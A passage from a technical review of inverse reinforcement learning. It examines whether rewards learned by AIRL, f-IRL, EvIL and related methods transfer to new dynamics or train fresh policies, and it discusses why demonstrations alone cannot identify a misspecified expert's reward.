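| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's old policy, not retrained | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | State and action, or state | −8.45 | 315.5 |

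The maze result is almost as good as possible. With the state-action reward, the new policy headed along the old path into the wall, as expected if the reward is the expert's log-probability.

The ant result is harder to judge. The healthy ant ran sideways, but with its front legs disabled it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. Copying the old gait could not have produced this, so the reward contained something about the task. But the new policy earned only 41% of what the same learning algorithm earned when trained on the true reward. The paper's summary that its rewards still produce "optimal or near-optimal behavior" fits the maze much better than the ant.

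The whole-trajectory rows say little about state-only rewards, because that method hardly learned the original tasks either.

According to the paper's appendix, g was a linear function of its inputs in the continuous tasks, while h was a neural network. This may explain part of the ant's success. The standard ant's state includes its forward velocity, so a linear reward can encode "run forwards" with a single weight, and that weight applies in every pose, including poses the healthy ant never took. A linear function also can't represent most of the shaping terms that a network could. If g had been a neural network, it would have been much more likely to assign wrong rewards to a crawling ant. The experiment is therefore evidence for AIRL with a narrow, well-chosen class of rewards.

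In the appendix, Fu and colleagues also warn that rewards from the end of training are difficult to optimise from scratch. The reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy, as the local costs in guided cost learning did. To reduce this effect, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations, and they claim only that it helps somewhat.

### What a state-only reward leaves out

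The restriction to the state has a cost even when nothing about the environment changes. The next table compares policies trained alongside each reward, using 50 demonstrations:

| Task | Random policy | Expert | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 |
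| HalfCheetah | −988.4 | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 |

On the first three tasks, the state-only restriction lowers performance only slightly. On HalfCheetah, the state-only version scores 891.9 against the expert's 1811.2, which is about two-thirds of the way from a random policy's score to the expert's.

The likely reason is that the true reward isn't state-only. The standard locomotion rewards subtract a penalty for large torques, which depends on the action. Forward speed is part of the state, but simulators usually calculate it from the distance covered during the step, which also depends a little on the current action. Wulfe and colleagues note that the maze's true reward is also a function of the current state and action. The nearly perfect maze score suggests that a small departure from a state-only reward can be harmless.

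Suppose we change the rover's reward so that every press of Go subtracts 0.5. The expert then leaves the Shade 77% of the time and stays in the Sun 90% of the time. No state-only reward can reproduce this, because under such a reward the odds of choosing the Sun depend only on how much more valuable the Sun is than the Shade, so the two percentages have to be equal. AIRL would have to compromise between them, and its policy would imitate the expert imperfectly.

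Poor imitation can therefore warn that the reward class is too narrow, but it can have other causes. HalfCheetah's shortfall, for example, could also come from the linear form of g or from unstable training. Good imitation doesn't show that the class is right either. If the dynamics are deterministic and the states form the single linked group that the theorem requires, only one state-only reward can fit the expert exactly, up to a constant. Even then, the expert's own reward might include actions. In the same way, the rover's two Hold features gave a perfect fit with the wrong reward.

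*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on both state and action, and instead restricts the shaping function by basing it on *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions influence what happens next. It presents the resulting reward as transferable. But every choice of value function yields a different reward that fits the same expert, and empowerment selects the true one only if it matches the expert's value function up to a constant. The two would differ for a robot whose goal is on a narrow ledge, where value is high but the robot's actions have little influence on what happens next.

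### A proposed repair of the theorem

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, respond to several criticisms of AIRL, including doubts about the linking condition. They build a three-state environment in which the middle state leads to each of the three states with probability ⅓ and each outer state leads only to itself. They argue that the reward is not determined in this environment, even though all its states are linked.

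They are right if every action in the middle state has these same odds, because the expert's choice then has no effect and reveals nothing about the reward. Linking is therefore not enough when the dynamics are random. But if three actions each lead to one of the states for certain, the original proof works. Zhang and colleagues miss this distinction because they average the transitions over the expert's actions, which removes the differences between actions that make the reward identifiable.

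Their replacement condition has the same weakness. It requires γP − I to have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of averaged transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. For any discount γ below 1, this matrix has full rank n, so the condition can hold only in the limit where γ reaches 1.

Even there, the rank condition isn't sufficient. In a ring of three states where the only action moves the agent clockwise, P − I has rank 2, as required, but the agent has no choices, so every reward fits its behaviour. If an action for staying put is later added, the learned reward could be highest in any of the three states.

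Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the rank condition and argue that large environments nearly always satisfy it. They draw each row of P at random, with no preference among the possible next states. One singular value of P − I is zero, and the others approach 1 as the number of states n grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that AIRL's failures to transfer come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it.

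That conclusion doesn't follow, because the rank condition doesn't identify the reward. The random matrices also let the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, whereas a robot's joints move only slightly between steps. Barriers in a simulated maze already pushed some singular values further from 1, and wider barriers pushed them further still.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from two experts with the same reward but different dynamics. They show that identifiability conditions that guarantee transfer when the experts' policies are known exactly can't guarantee it when the learner has only demonstrations.

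This may happen because an error in the estimated policy causes a larger error in h when actions have little effect on the next state. In the rover example with reliable buttons, an error of 0.1 in the estimated log-odds of pressing Go causes an error of 0.11 in the difference between h(Sun) and h(Shade). If the choice of button changes the chance of ending up in the Sun by only ten percentage points, the error in that difference grows to 1.1. In a simulator with short time steps, one action usually has a similarly small effect on the next state.

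### Attempts to reproduce the transfer results

Other researchers' experiments with AIRL have given conflicting results on whether its rewards transfer. Gleave and colleagues ran the maze experiment with nine training runs per reward. The policy trained alongside the state-only reward returned −5.43. New policies trained on the frozen reward averaged −27.3 in the original maze and −22.7 in the altered one. The state-action reward did slightly worse, at −30.7 and −29.0. Removing actions from the reward improved returns by only a few points in this replication, whereas the original experiment showed near-perfect transfer.

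Results on the disabled ant are also mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that it couldn't reproduce AIRL's published performance, even with the original ant code. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a version of AIRL that reuses old experience. The learned reward failed to train a new gait for the disabled ant. It succeeded in the maze, but results varied widely between runs. The paper suggests that the original ant's proportions may have helped, because the design enlarged two legs and shrank the other two.

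Zhang and colleagues report the most favourable results. They tested three pairs of mazes, the ant with disabled legs, and an ant with legs twice the normal length, with five runs each. They learned the reward with PPO, an algorithm that trains only on the current policy's experience, and trained the new policy with SAC, which reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. On all five transfers, the new policy came close to one trained with SAC on the true reward. When they used SAC to learn the reward, transfer was poor. The good results also held across six rewards saved late in training, so they did not depend on stopping at one particular point.

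These experiments make it plausible that some of the failures elsewhere came from training rather than from AIRL's basic design. The papers' explanations for these failures are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues blame SAC's entropy term, which they say adds the old policy's log-probabilities to the reward. But their derivation assumes that only the learner values entropy. AIRL's theory assumes that the expert does too, in which case the extra term disappears. The follow-up on random matrices attributes the failures to the variance of importance weights in algorithms that reuse experience, but SAC doesn't normally use such weights. PPO and SAC differ in several ways, and neither paper isolates the one that matters.

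It is also unclear which reward they transferred. As printed, their algorithm trains the new policy on log D − log(1 − D) rather than on g. This reward equals f − log π, so it still contains the old policy, and at a perfect optimum it is zero on every transition that the old environment allows. Since the new policy scored well, either training stopped short of the optimum or the program differed from the printed algorithm. In both cases, the good scores are weak evidence about g.

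Results on other altered ants vary widely with the alteration. In *oIRL* (2020), policies trained on AIRL's reward averaged 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on a task called Big Ant. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) reports AIRL returns between −62 and −3,253 on three modified ants, but there the learner apparently imitated a standard ant's demonstrations while controlling a different body, so these low scores reflect imitation under a mismatch rather than failed transfer of a frozen reward.

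### Which claim the results support

AIRL's learned reward matches the true reward in small finite problems, where the planner is exact and the true reward depends only on the state. In continuous control, the original experiments support transfer after one change to a maze and partial transfer after one change to a simulated ant. Testing a single altered environment can't establish that a reward is disentangled under *all* dynamics.

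In the maze, the state-only reward that Gleave and colleagues learned was far from the true one in EPIC distance, which is direct evidence against equality. The ant experiments measured only returns, which can't show whether the learned reward ranks policies correctly. Fu and colleagues did not report what happens when a new policy trains on the frozen reward in the original maze or with the healthy ant, so their experiments don't test the retraining claim.

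## Training a new policy on the learned reward

Some learned rewards fail the retraining test, including the almond-pouring cost function and the AIRL rewards that Gleave and colleagues reused in the original maze. Experiments on simulated walking robots have produced conflicting results. New policies stall or earn negative returns in one study, while in another they come close to the expert's performance after a single demonstration.

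### Fresh policies that stall

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran the test on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each expert for 50 million steps with PPO and recorded 100 trajectories. They built their learner on GAIL, with a discriminator that sees only states and a penalty that keeps its output from changing too steeply. When training ended, they froze the reward and trained new policies on it from five random seeds.

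On Ant, the new policies earned a negative true return. On the other three robots, the return rose and then leveled off below the expert's. The results appear as learning curves, so there are no exact scores to compare. The policies fell short even though the learner had 100 demonstrations and PPO could solve the tasks, since it had produced the experts.

Sapora and colleagues attribute the problem to how modern methods split training between the reward and the policy. Classical IRL solves a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. If it trains each policy from scratch, every round tests whether the current reward can train a new policy, and a final policy that matches the expert shows that the final reward can. GAIL and AIRL instead alternate small updates to the reward and the policy, so, as in guided cost learning, only the original policy learns from the full sequence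 of reward corrections.

The objective offers no protection against this. Sapora and colleagues treat IRL as a game in which the reward player tries to maximise

J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

where J is the expected return under the candidate reward f, π_E is the expert and π is the learner. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the difference is zero for every f. The data then give no reason to keep a reward that a beginner could learn from, and the choice is left to the regularisers and to whatever the network happened to contain.

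The learner made 2,441 reward updates in about 50 million simulator steps. The classical approach would solve each of those rewards in turn, which would take about 120 billion steps if each one needed the 50 million that the expert did.

### Old data, ensembles and resets

The proposed remedies are meant to provide some of the benefit of full solutions with less computation. The discriminator trains on the trajectories of all past policies, not just the latest one, which helps it keep penalising early mistakes. The reward is the average from five discriminators, each paired with its own policy. The algorithm also occasionally replaces a policy with a random one, less often as training goes on. Sapora and colleagues call this combination, with some extra regularisation, IRL++.

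An ablation gives the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the states that the learner visited:

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Plain IRL with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Plain IRL with a penalty on large weights | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Plain IRL with all past data | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Plain IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
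| All remedies | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All remedies except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets account for most of the improvement. Adding them to plain IRL with five learners raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.63, close to the complete method's 0.67, and removing them from the complete method loses most of the gain. This fits the explanation fairly well, since a reset exposes the discriminator to early-training behaviour again late in training. Using a larger network gave worse results, so a lack of capacity does not explain the plain version's poor performance.

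A correlation of 0.67 is still modest, because a linear function of the learned reward would explain only about 45% of the variation in the true reward. The correlation also covers only states that the learner visited, and reward shaping can lower it without harming the policy trained on the learned reward.

Given enough training time, policies retrained on the IRL++ reward did much better than those retrained on the plain IRL reward. This supports the claim that the IRL++ reward can be used to train new policies. It is weaker evidence that the learned reward matches the true one, because a reward learned from old policies depends on the training history, and two runs could produce different rewards that are both good enough for retraining.

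### An evolved shaping term

On Walker and Ant, retraining on the IRL++ reward was slow. The IRL objective can't fix this, because it gives a reward and a shaped copy of it the same score, even if one is much easier to learn from. Sapora and colleagues therefore add a shaping term after IRL has finished, and choose it by *evolution strategies*, a search method that needs no derivatives:

1. Make 64 copies of the network for the potential Φ, each with random noise added to its weights.
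2. For each copy, train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward plus Φ(s′) − Φ(s).
3. Score the copy by the area under the policy's learning curve, so that early progress counts.
4. Move the original weights towards the noise that scored well, and repeat.

The learning curve in step 3 uses the learned reward, since the true one is supposed to be unknown. At the last step of an episode, the shaping term is Φ(s₁) − Φ(s_H), which returns the potential to its starting value, so the shaping terms add up to zero over a full episode. A copy therefore can't improve its score just by making its rewards larger.

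In theory, the best potential is the value function of the optimal policy. With deterministic dynamics, it turns the reward into the advantage of each action, so a learner only has to look one step ahead. As a baseline, the experimenters used the value network from the expert's training. It helped on Ant but slowed training on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suspect the network was accurate only in states the expert visits, whereas a new policy needs guidance in other states.

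With the evolved term, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points above policies trained on the plain IRL reward. Evolving the term required 19,200 training runs (300 generations of 64 policies). For Hopper and Walker, each run covered the first 20% of normal training, so the total was equivalent to 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues accept that this makes sense only when simulation takes little compute and the final training happens somewhere much harder to run, such as on a real robot.

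Shaping doesn't change which policies are best, so any gain from it must come from easier optimisation. Some of the shortfall in a retraining test can therefore come from difficult optimisation, even when the learned reward's best policy is a good one.

Scoring both policies on the *learned* reward as well can distinguish a wrong reward from failed optimisation. Under the patchy reward, the new policy earned a higher learned return than the sampler, so it had optimised successfully and the reward was wrong. If the new policy scores lower than the sampler on both rewards, it has failed to optimise, and the test can't establish whether fully optimising the learned reward would produce a good policy.

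EvIL also includes two transfer tests. In one, the robot takes a random action 5% of the time. The other uses ten sampled versions of each robot with different limb sizes and joint ranges. Policies retrained on the frozen reward, with the shaping term evolved in the original environment, did better than both behaviour cloning and policies retrained without the shaping term. Behaviour cloning is a weak comparison here. Running the policy trained alongside the reward on the new robot, without further training, would have been a better check on whether the reward itself transferred.

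### How f-IRL changes the reward

*f-IRL*, however, successfully trained new policies on its learned rewards. The method fits a state-only reward so that a maximum entropy learner visits each state as often as the expert does.

Write ρ_E(s) for the expert's distribution over states and ρ(s) for the learner's. The loss is an *f-divergence*, a family of distances between distributions that includes the KL divergence in either direction and the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

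L(θ) = ∫ f(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)) ρ(s) ds

To reduce L by changing the reward, one needs to know how the reward affects ρ. Under the maximum entropy model, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(R(τ)/α), where α is the weight on entropy. The average of any quantity G(τ) then changes with the reward's weights according to

∇E[G] = (1/α) cov(G, ∇R)

Raising the reward of certain trajectories makes them more common, so the average of G rises if those trajectories have a high G. Taking G to be the number of visits to a state, divided by the episode length T, gives the gradient of ρ at that state. The chain rule does the rest:

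∇L = (1/αT) cov( Σₜ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) ), with h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u)

For the forward KL divergence, h(u) is −u. A gradient descent step therefore raises the reward along trajectories with a high total of ρ_E/ρ, which pass through states the learner visits less often than the expert does. Suppose the expert spends 20% of its time with one foot off the ground and the learner spends 5%. Then ρ_E/ρ is 4 for those states and about 0.84 for the others. A ten-step trajectory with two such steps has a total of 14.7, and one with none has 8.4, so the update raises the reward for lifting the foot. The other common divergences use a different h, but it always falls as u rises, so the reward moves in the same general direction.

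f-IRL estimates the ratio from data with a discriminator, whose output it uses only to update a separate reward network. When the policy matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the covariance is zero, so the network stops changing and keeps the reward it has learned. GAIL also trains a discriminator but uses its output directly as the reward, which becomes the same everywhere once the policy matches the expert.

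The exact gradient gives little guidance early in training, when the learner rarely visits the expert's states. In the benchmark experiments, f-IRL therefore computes the covariance over a mixture of ten learner trajectories and ten drawn from the demonstrations. This biases the gradient until the learner's distribution matches the expert's.

### Retraining from one demonstration

The f-IRL experiments trained experts with SAC and gave each algorithm one expert trajectory. They then trained a new SAC policy to convergence on each final learned reward. The table shows returns under the true reward as a share of the expert's. The f-IRL columns average results across the method's three divergences, and the returns of policies trained alongside the reward come from three runs.

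| Task | Maximum entropy IRL, trained alongside | Maximum entropy IRL, new policy | f-IRL, trained alongside | f-IRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

These results are good and show nothing like the stalling that Sapora and colleagues found. The HalfCheetah result is the most convincing because its episodes can't end early. The apparent improvement on Ant is less certain, because the maximum entropy runs on that task had a mean return of 3,179 and a standard deviation of 2,721. At least one run must have gone badly, and the average after retraining depends heavily on which rewards were included.

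Maximum entropy IRL did about as well as f-IRL, so f-IRL's new gradient can't be the reason for the success. The amount of policy training seems a more likely reason. Both methods in the f-IRL experiments continued from the previous policy and ran SAC for ten episodes, or up to 10,000 simulator steps, between reward updates. SAC normally updates its networks about once per step. The learner in EvIL collected 20,480 steps between reward updates but, according to its settings, updated the policy only once on them. It also started with a reward learning rate a hundred times higher, although the rate fell during training.

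On this reading, the two papers agree more than their main claims suggest. Neither method solved each reward from scratch, but the f-IRL experiments came much closer, and their reward changed slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Small policy steps would then be a problem only to the extent that the policy falls behind the reward.

Other differences could matter as much. The f-IRL experiments used SAC throughout and EvIL used PPO, so the new policies explored differently. The physics simulators also differed, and f-IRL penalized large weights from the start. Varying only the amount of policy training per reward update would settle the question, but neither paper does this.

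### AIRL in the same experiments

AIRL did so badly in the f-IRL benchmark that there was little point in retraining on its rewards. With one, four or sixteen demonstrations, its policies earned 1% of the expert's return on Hopper, 19% on HalfCheetah, and nothing on Walker or Ant. The experimenters retrained only on the HalfCheetah reward, and the new policy earned −3% of the expert's return. They report extensive tuning, but Fu and colleagues' own AIRL policies had earned a far larger share of their experts' returns.

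The raw scores explain part of the contradiction. The failed HalfCheetah policy had a return of about 2,370, higher than the 1,811 of the expert in the AIRL paper. It counts as 19% of expert performance because the new expert, trained with SAC, scored over 12,000. The two papers may have used different versions of the task, so the comparison is rough, but the later one clearly set a much higher standard. The Ant results are harder to reconcile. With a state-only reward, the new implementation scored −55, whereas Fu and colleagues reported 1,089.

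The new implementation replaced TRPO, which learns only from the current policy's data, with SAC, which reuses old data. AIRL's discriminator uses the current policy's action probabilities, which don't describe how an earlier policy chose its actions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AIRL's rewards also transferred poorly when SAC did the learning. The new implementation also had a larger reward network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, whereas Fu and colleagues used a linear reward on the continuous tasks. A shortage of demonstrations is less likely to be the cause, because sixteen were no better than one.

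The f-IRL paper argues that AIRL's importance weights, like those in the whole-trajectory version, are accurate only at the optimum, so the gradient is biased before training reaches it. The criticism is sound, but the original AIRL had the same bias and still learned to imitate, so the bias alone can't explain the difference between the two sets of scores.

The f-IRL paper repeated the transfer test on the ant with two disabled legs. New policies earned 141.1 when trained on the f-IRL reward and 145.5 on the maximum entropy reward. The paper compares these with figures copied from Fu and colleagues: 130.3 for AIRL, 315.5 for training on the true reward, and −29.9 for GAIL's old policy. The GAIL figure seems to be a mistake, because in the original table −29.9 is GAIL's score in the maze, and its score on the ant is −58.8. The mistake slightly overstates GAIL's performance but doesn't affect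 the conclusion.

The copied 315.5 matters more because it came from the original learning algorithm, while the new policies used SAC, which might have earned more on the true reward. A policy trained on the f-IRL reward therefore earns 45% of what one trained on the true reward does, or possibly less. An appendix reports a higher f-IRL score of 232.5, but that is the best of several runs, with up to 50 demonstrations, and the other methods' scores are unchanged there.

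A further experiment used a learned reward as a shaping potential. A point moves in a square room and must reach the far corner for a reward of 1, while two nearer corners give a reward of 0.1. SAC alone always ended up at one of the nearer corners. The experimenters first ran f-IRL with a target of visiting the whole room evenly, which produced a reward that grows with distance from the start. Adding the change in this reward at each step to the task's own reward helped SAC reach the far corner. The learned reward was useful here, but the experiment doesn't test whether f-IRL can recover a true reward, because the target wasn't derived from an expert's reward.

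### Better policies, worse rewards

The clearest controlled evidence on why retraining fails comes from rewards learned from preferences, not from IRL. McKinney and colleagues trained reward networks on HalfCheetah from 2,000 comparisons of paired 50-step segments. They generated the answers from the true reward, using the same probability model the algorithm assumed. They collected the segments over 50 rounds from the sampler, the policy that trains alongside the reward.

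They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. More training improved the sampler but made the new policies worse.

The number of comparisons was the same throughout, but the segments being compared differed. A sampler trained for 8 million steps becomes good early on, so most of its segments show good running, and the network mainly learns to tell good running from slightly better running. With 1 million steps, the segments range from flailing to running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data from the longer run teaches the network too little about how a bad policy becomes a good one, which is the information needed to train a new policy.

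This experiment rules out several other explanations. Episodes have a fixed length, so there is no bias from early endings. This version of HalfCheetah adds the robot's horizontal position to the state, so the true reward is a nearly linear function of the network's inputs. The model of the person answering was also correct. The likely cause is therefore coverage, perhaps along with the difficulty of optimising the reward.

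This result may or may not carry over to IRL. Expert demonstrations are an extreme case of data from the high-reward region, which suggests that IRL should be more vulnerable. But IRL also learns from the sampler's failures, and algorithms differ in how much of that data they retain. If the same mechanism were at work in IRL, we would expect past data and resets to help, as they do in EvIL.

The effect didn't appear in every environment. In a 10 × 10 grid, new policies performed about as well after more sampler training as before. The learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps, but new policies trained on the learned reward performed no worse.

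McKinney and colleagues also tested ensembles in their two-room grid. With a single reward network, some new policies did far better than the sampler, but nearly as many earned almost no reward. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The sampler's performance hardly changed, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the improvement.

Averaging reduces random errors. Suppose a network's error on an unvisited square has a standard deviation of 1, and an error above 2 is enough to attract a new policy. A single network makes such an error 2.3% of the time. If five networks err independently, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.45 and exceeds 2 about four times in a million. But the networks train on similar data with the same gap in coverage, so their errors may well share a component that averaging doesn't reduce. This may be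 why five learners alone raised the correlation in EvIL only to 0.14.

### High only near the demonstrations

If the learned reward is spuriously high in some states, a new policy trained on it will learn to go to those states. If the reward is instead high along the demonstrations and flat elsewhere, the optimal policy may be good but hard to learn. An untrained policy far from the demonstrations gets the same reward whatever it does, so the reward gives it no information about which actions are better.

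*BC-IRL* (2023) reports that maximum entropy methods tend to learn rewards that overfit to the demonstrations and give little useful information in states the expert didn't visit. Its proposed method updates a policy using the current reward, checks how well the updated policy reproduces the expert's actions, and adjusts the reward to improve that match. On two continuous robot tasks, the resulting rewards led to more than twice the success rate of the alternatives in the harder generalisation tests. The method is similar to running a small retraining test inside the training loop, but a reward chosen for how well it trains a policy need not resemble the expert's own reward.

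Full-scale robot benchmarks make it hard to tell which of these problems has occurred. *DERAIL* (2020) instead uses very small tasks that each test a single ability. One pair of tasks, for example, tests whether an algorithm is biased toward ending episodes early or prolonging them. Failing one of these tasks is a specific reason to doubt that a method will recover Walker's reward, though passing them doesn't show that it will.

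### Recent claims and the tests behind them

Newer papers often claim to recover rewards well, but the strength of the evidence depends on how they test this. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) treat the reward for each state and action as random and try to learn its whole distribution from recorded data, rather than a single number. The reward might be random in this way for an animal whose dopamine response to the same event varies from trial to trial.

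Their criterion is *stochastic dominance*: for every threshold, the expert should be at least as likely as the learner to earn a return above it. Writing F_E and F_π for the cumulative distributions of the two returns, the reward minimises

∫ max(0, F_E(z) − F_π(z)) dz

plus a regulariser. This looks at the spread and tails of the return as well as its average. But a reward that is always zero gives both sides the same return and so has no violation at all. Shaping shifts both returns by the same amount when the start is fixed, which leaves the integral unchanged. The criterion therefore keeps the old ambiguities, and the prior has to resolve them.

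Wu and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance on MuJoCo tasks. Their method trains the policy together with the reward, so a high return is evidence that this policy imitates the expert well, but it doesn't test whether a new policy trained on the learned reward would also do well.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the alternation between reward and policy altogether. They begin with a *diffusion policy*, a network that imitates the expert by turning random noise into actions step by step. Training it yields an estimate of the direction in which a small change to an action would make it more typical of the expert. Under the maximum entropy model with no prior preference among actions, this direction gives the slope of Q:

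∇ₐ log π(a | s) = (1/α) ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

These slopes determine how Q varies between actions in the same state, up to an unknown offset b(s) for each state. The algorithm then estimates V from Q, chooses b, and computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′). It doesn't need a policy trained by reinforcement learning at any stage, which makes it two to three times faster than the fastest alternative on most tasks, but anyone who wants a new policy still has to train one afterwards.

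The demonstrations can't determine the offset b(s), which is one free number per state. Chen and colleagues choose it by minimizing the sum of the squared implied rewards and setting Q to zero where an episode has ended. A similar rule gave the rover a reward that failed when the wires crossed. Chen and colleagues found that results got worse without the offset, so the choice helps on their tasks, but it acts as a prior and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

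Their evidence differs from task to task. On PointMaze and on Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete four kitchen subtasks, they trained a new SAC policy on the learned reward. That is a true retraining test. They also measured the correlation between learned and true rewards on a common set of states and actions. For the three mazes, with the default settings, the results were:

| Maze | Correlation with the true reward | Success rate of the new policy |
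|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 0.83 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 31% |

The large maze has the highest correlation and the lowest success rate. The learned reward may be wrong in a few places that matter a great deal, or SAC may have trouble finding a distant goal under any reward. Training SAC on the true reward would test the second explanation. In either case, the correlation did not predict whether the reward could train a policy, and the paper's description of its rewards as "highly effective" fits only the smallest maze.

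The method also produced returns of 83% to 90% of the expert's on Hopper, Walker and Swimmer. These presumably come from new policies as well, since the method outputs a reward, but the paper doesn't describe how they were trained. When the experimenters replaced the uniform baseline over actions with a different reference policy, the range became 66% to 94%. They acknowledge that demonstrations alone can't separate the expert's reward from the habits the reference policy represents.

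On the two remaining tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place and turning a pen in a robot hand, they collected equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and checked whether the learned reward could distinguish them. They did not train a policy on the reward. A reward can separate the two groups perfectly and still fail at retraining, because the test set contains only some of the ways to go wrong. The patchy reward, for example, would pass if none of the bad trajectories entered the Ditch. Retraining is a harder test because it pushes the new policy toward whatever the reward overvalues.

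## When the expert does not fit the assumed model

In most of the experiments so far, the expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it chose its actions roughly as the IRL algorithm assumed. A human demonstrator may plan badly, hold false beliefs or care less about the future than the algorithm assumes. The algorithm can then infer the wrong reward, even if it has unlimited demonstrations and fits them perfectly.

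Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the rule by which the algorithm assumes people turn a reward into behaviour, and g for the rule they really follow. The algorithm observes g(R\*), the behaviour that the true reward R\* produces, and returns a reward R_h for which

f(R_h) = g(R\*)

The assumed model is *misspecified* if f and g differ. As long as some reward satisfies this equation, the fit gives no warning.

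### One choice, three mistakes

Suppose an operator guiding a robot arm can drop a part into a near bin or carry it to a far bin, which takes ten more steps. A part in the near bin is worth 1 to her. The carry succeeds 90% of the time, and a failed carry is worth nothing. She chooses the far bin 80% of the time. The algorithm has to infer x, how much a part in the far bin is worth to her.

Let α be her noise level (the weight on entropy), γ her discount and p the success rate she believes in. Under the maximum entropy model,

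α log 4 = γ¹⁰ p x − 1

The algorithm assumes α = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, which gives x = 2.93. The table shows the true value of x if one of these assumptions is wrong.

| What is true of the operator | True value of x |
|---|---|
| She fits the assumptions | 2.93 |
| She is half as noisy (α = 0.5) | 2.08 |
| She discounts more steeply (γ = 0.9) | 7.60 |
| She believes that carries succeed half the time (p = 0.5) | 5.28 |

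The algorithm returns 2.93 in all four cases and reproduces her choices exactly. Suppose the near bin's value rises to 4 in the last case. At the real success rate, carrying a part to the far bin is worth 4.30 to her, but the algorithm estimates 2.39, so a robot that uses the learned reward wrongly picks the near bin.

Assuming the wrong noise level does the least harm. Because the near bin's value is fixed, the whole error goes into the far bin's value, but the far bin still comes out as the better choice. If the near bin's value were also unknown, doubling the assumed noise could double both values, which would not change any decision.

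### Can behaviour reveal the flaws too?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer both the operator's reward and her flaws from her behaviour alone. They call any rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*, and describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is now the planner, R is the reward and p(R) is the policy we observe. For any reward and any policy, some planner maps the reward to the policy, so observing the policy doesn't rule out any reward.

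If the operator always uses the far bin, for example, all of these pairs fit:

- She wants parts in the far bin and plans well.
- She wants parts anywhere but the far bin and always picks the worst option by her own standards.
- She wants nothing, and carries parts to the far bin out of habit.
- She finds each of her own movements rewarding in itself and never looks beyond the next one.

Observing the expert in more environments doesn't necessarily help. A second environment can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping when the model of the expert is right. But an expert who minimises −R behaves exactly like one who maximises R, whatever the dynamics, so adding environments can't distinguish between them.

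Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. A few extra lines in the program for the true pair can run the planner on the reward, store the resulting policy and attach a reward of zero. The "habit" explanation is therefore never much longer than the true one, and neither is the explanation in which the movements themselves are rewarded. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so simplicity can't separate a person's goals from their exact opposite.

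They also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such details.

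Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that the potential loss is large. For any policy a helper robot follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward. Since behaviour doesn't rule out any reward, this one could be the true reward.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages the true planner-reward pair is the simplest. Their result covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. This restriction seems fair because a language that made the true pair simplest would need to have that pair built in.

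The maximum entropy model avoids having to infer the planner from nothing by fixing it in advance and learning only the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of solution. They point out that people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose looking for a minimal set.

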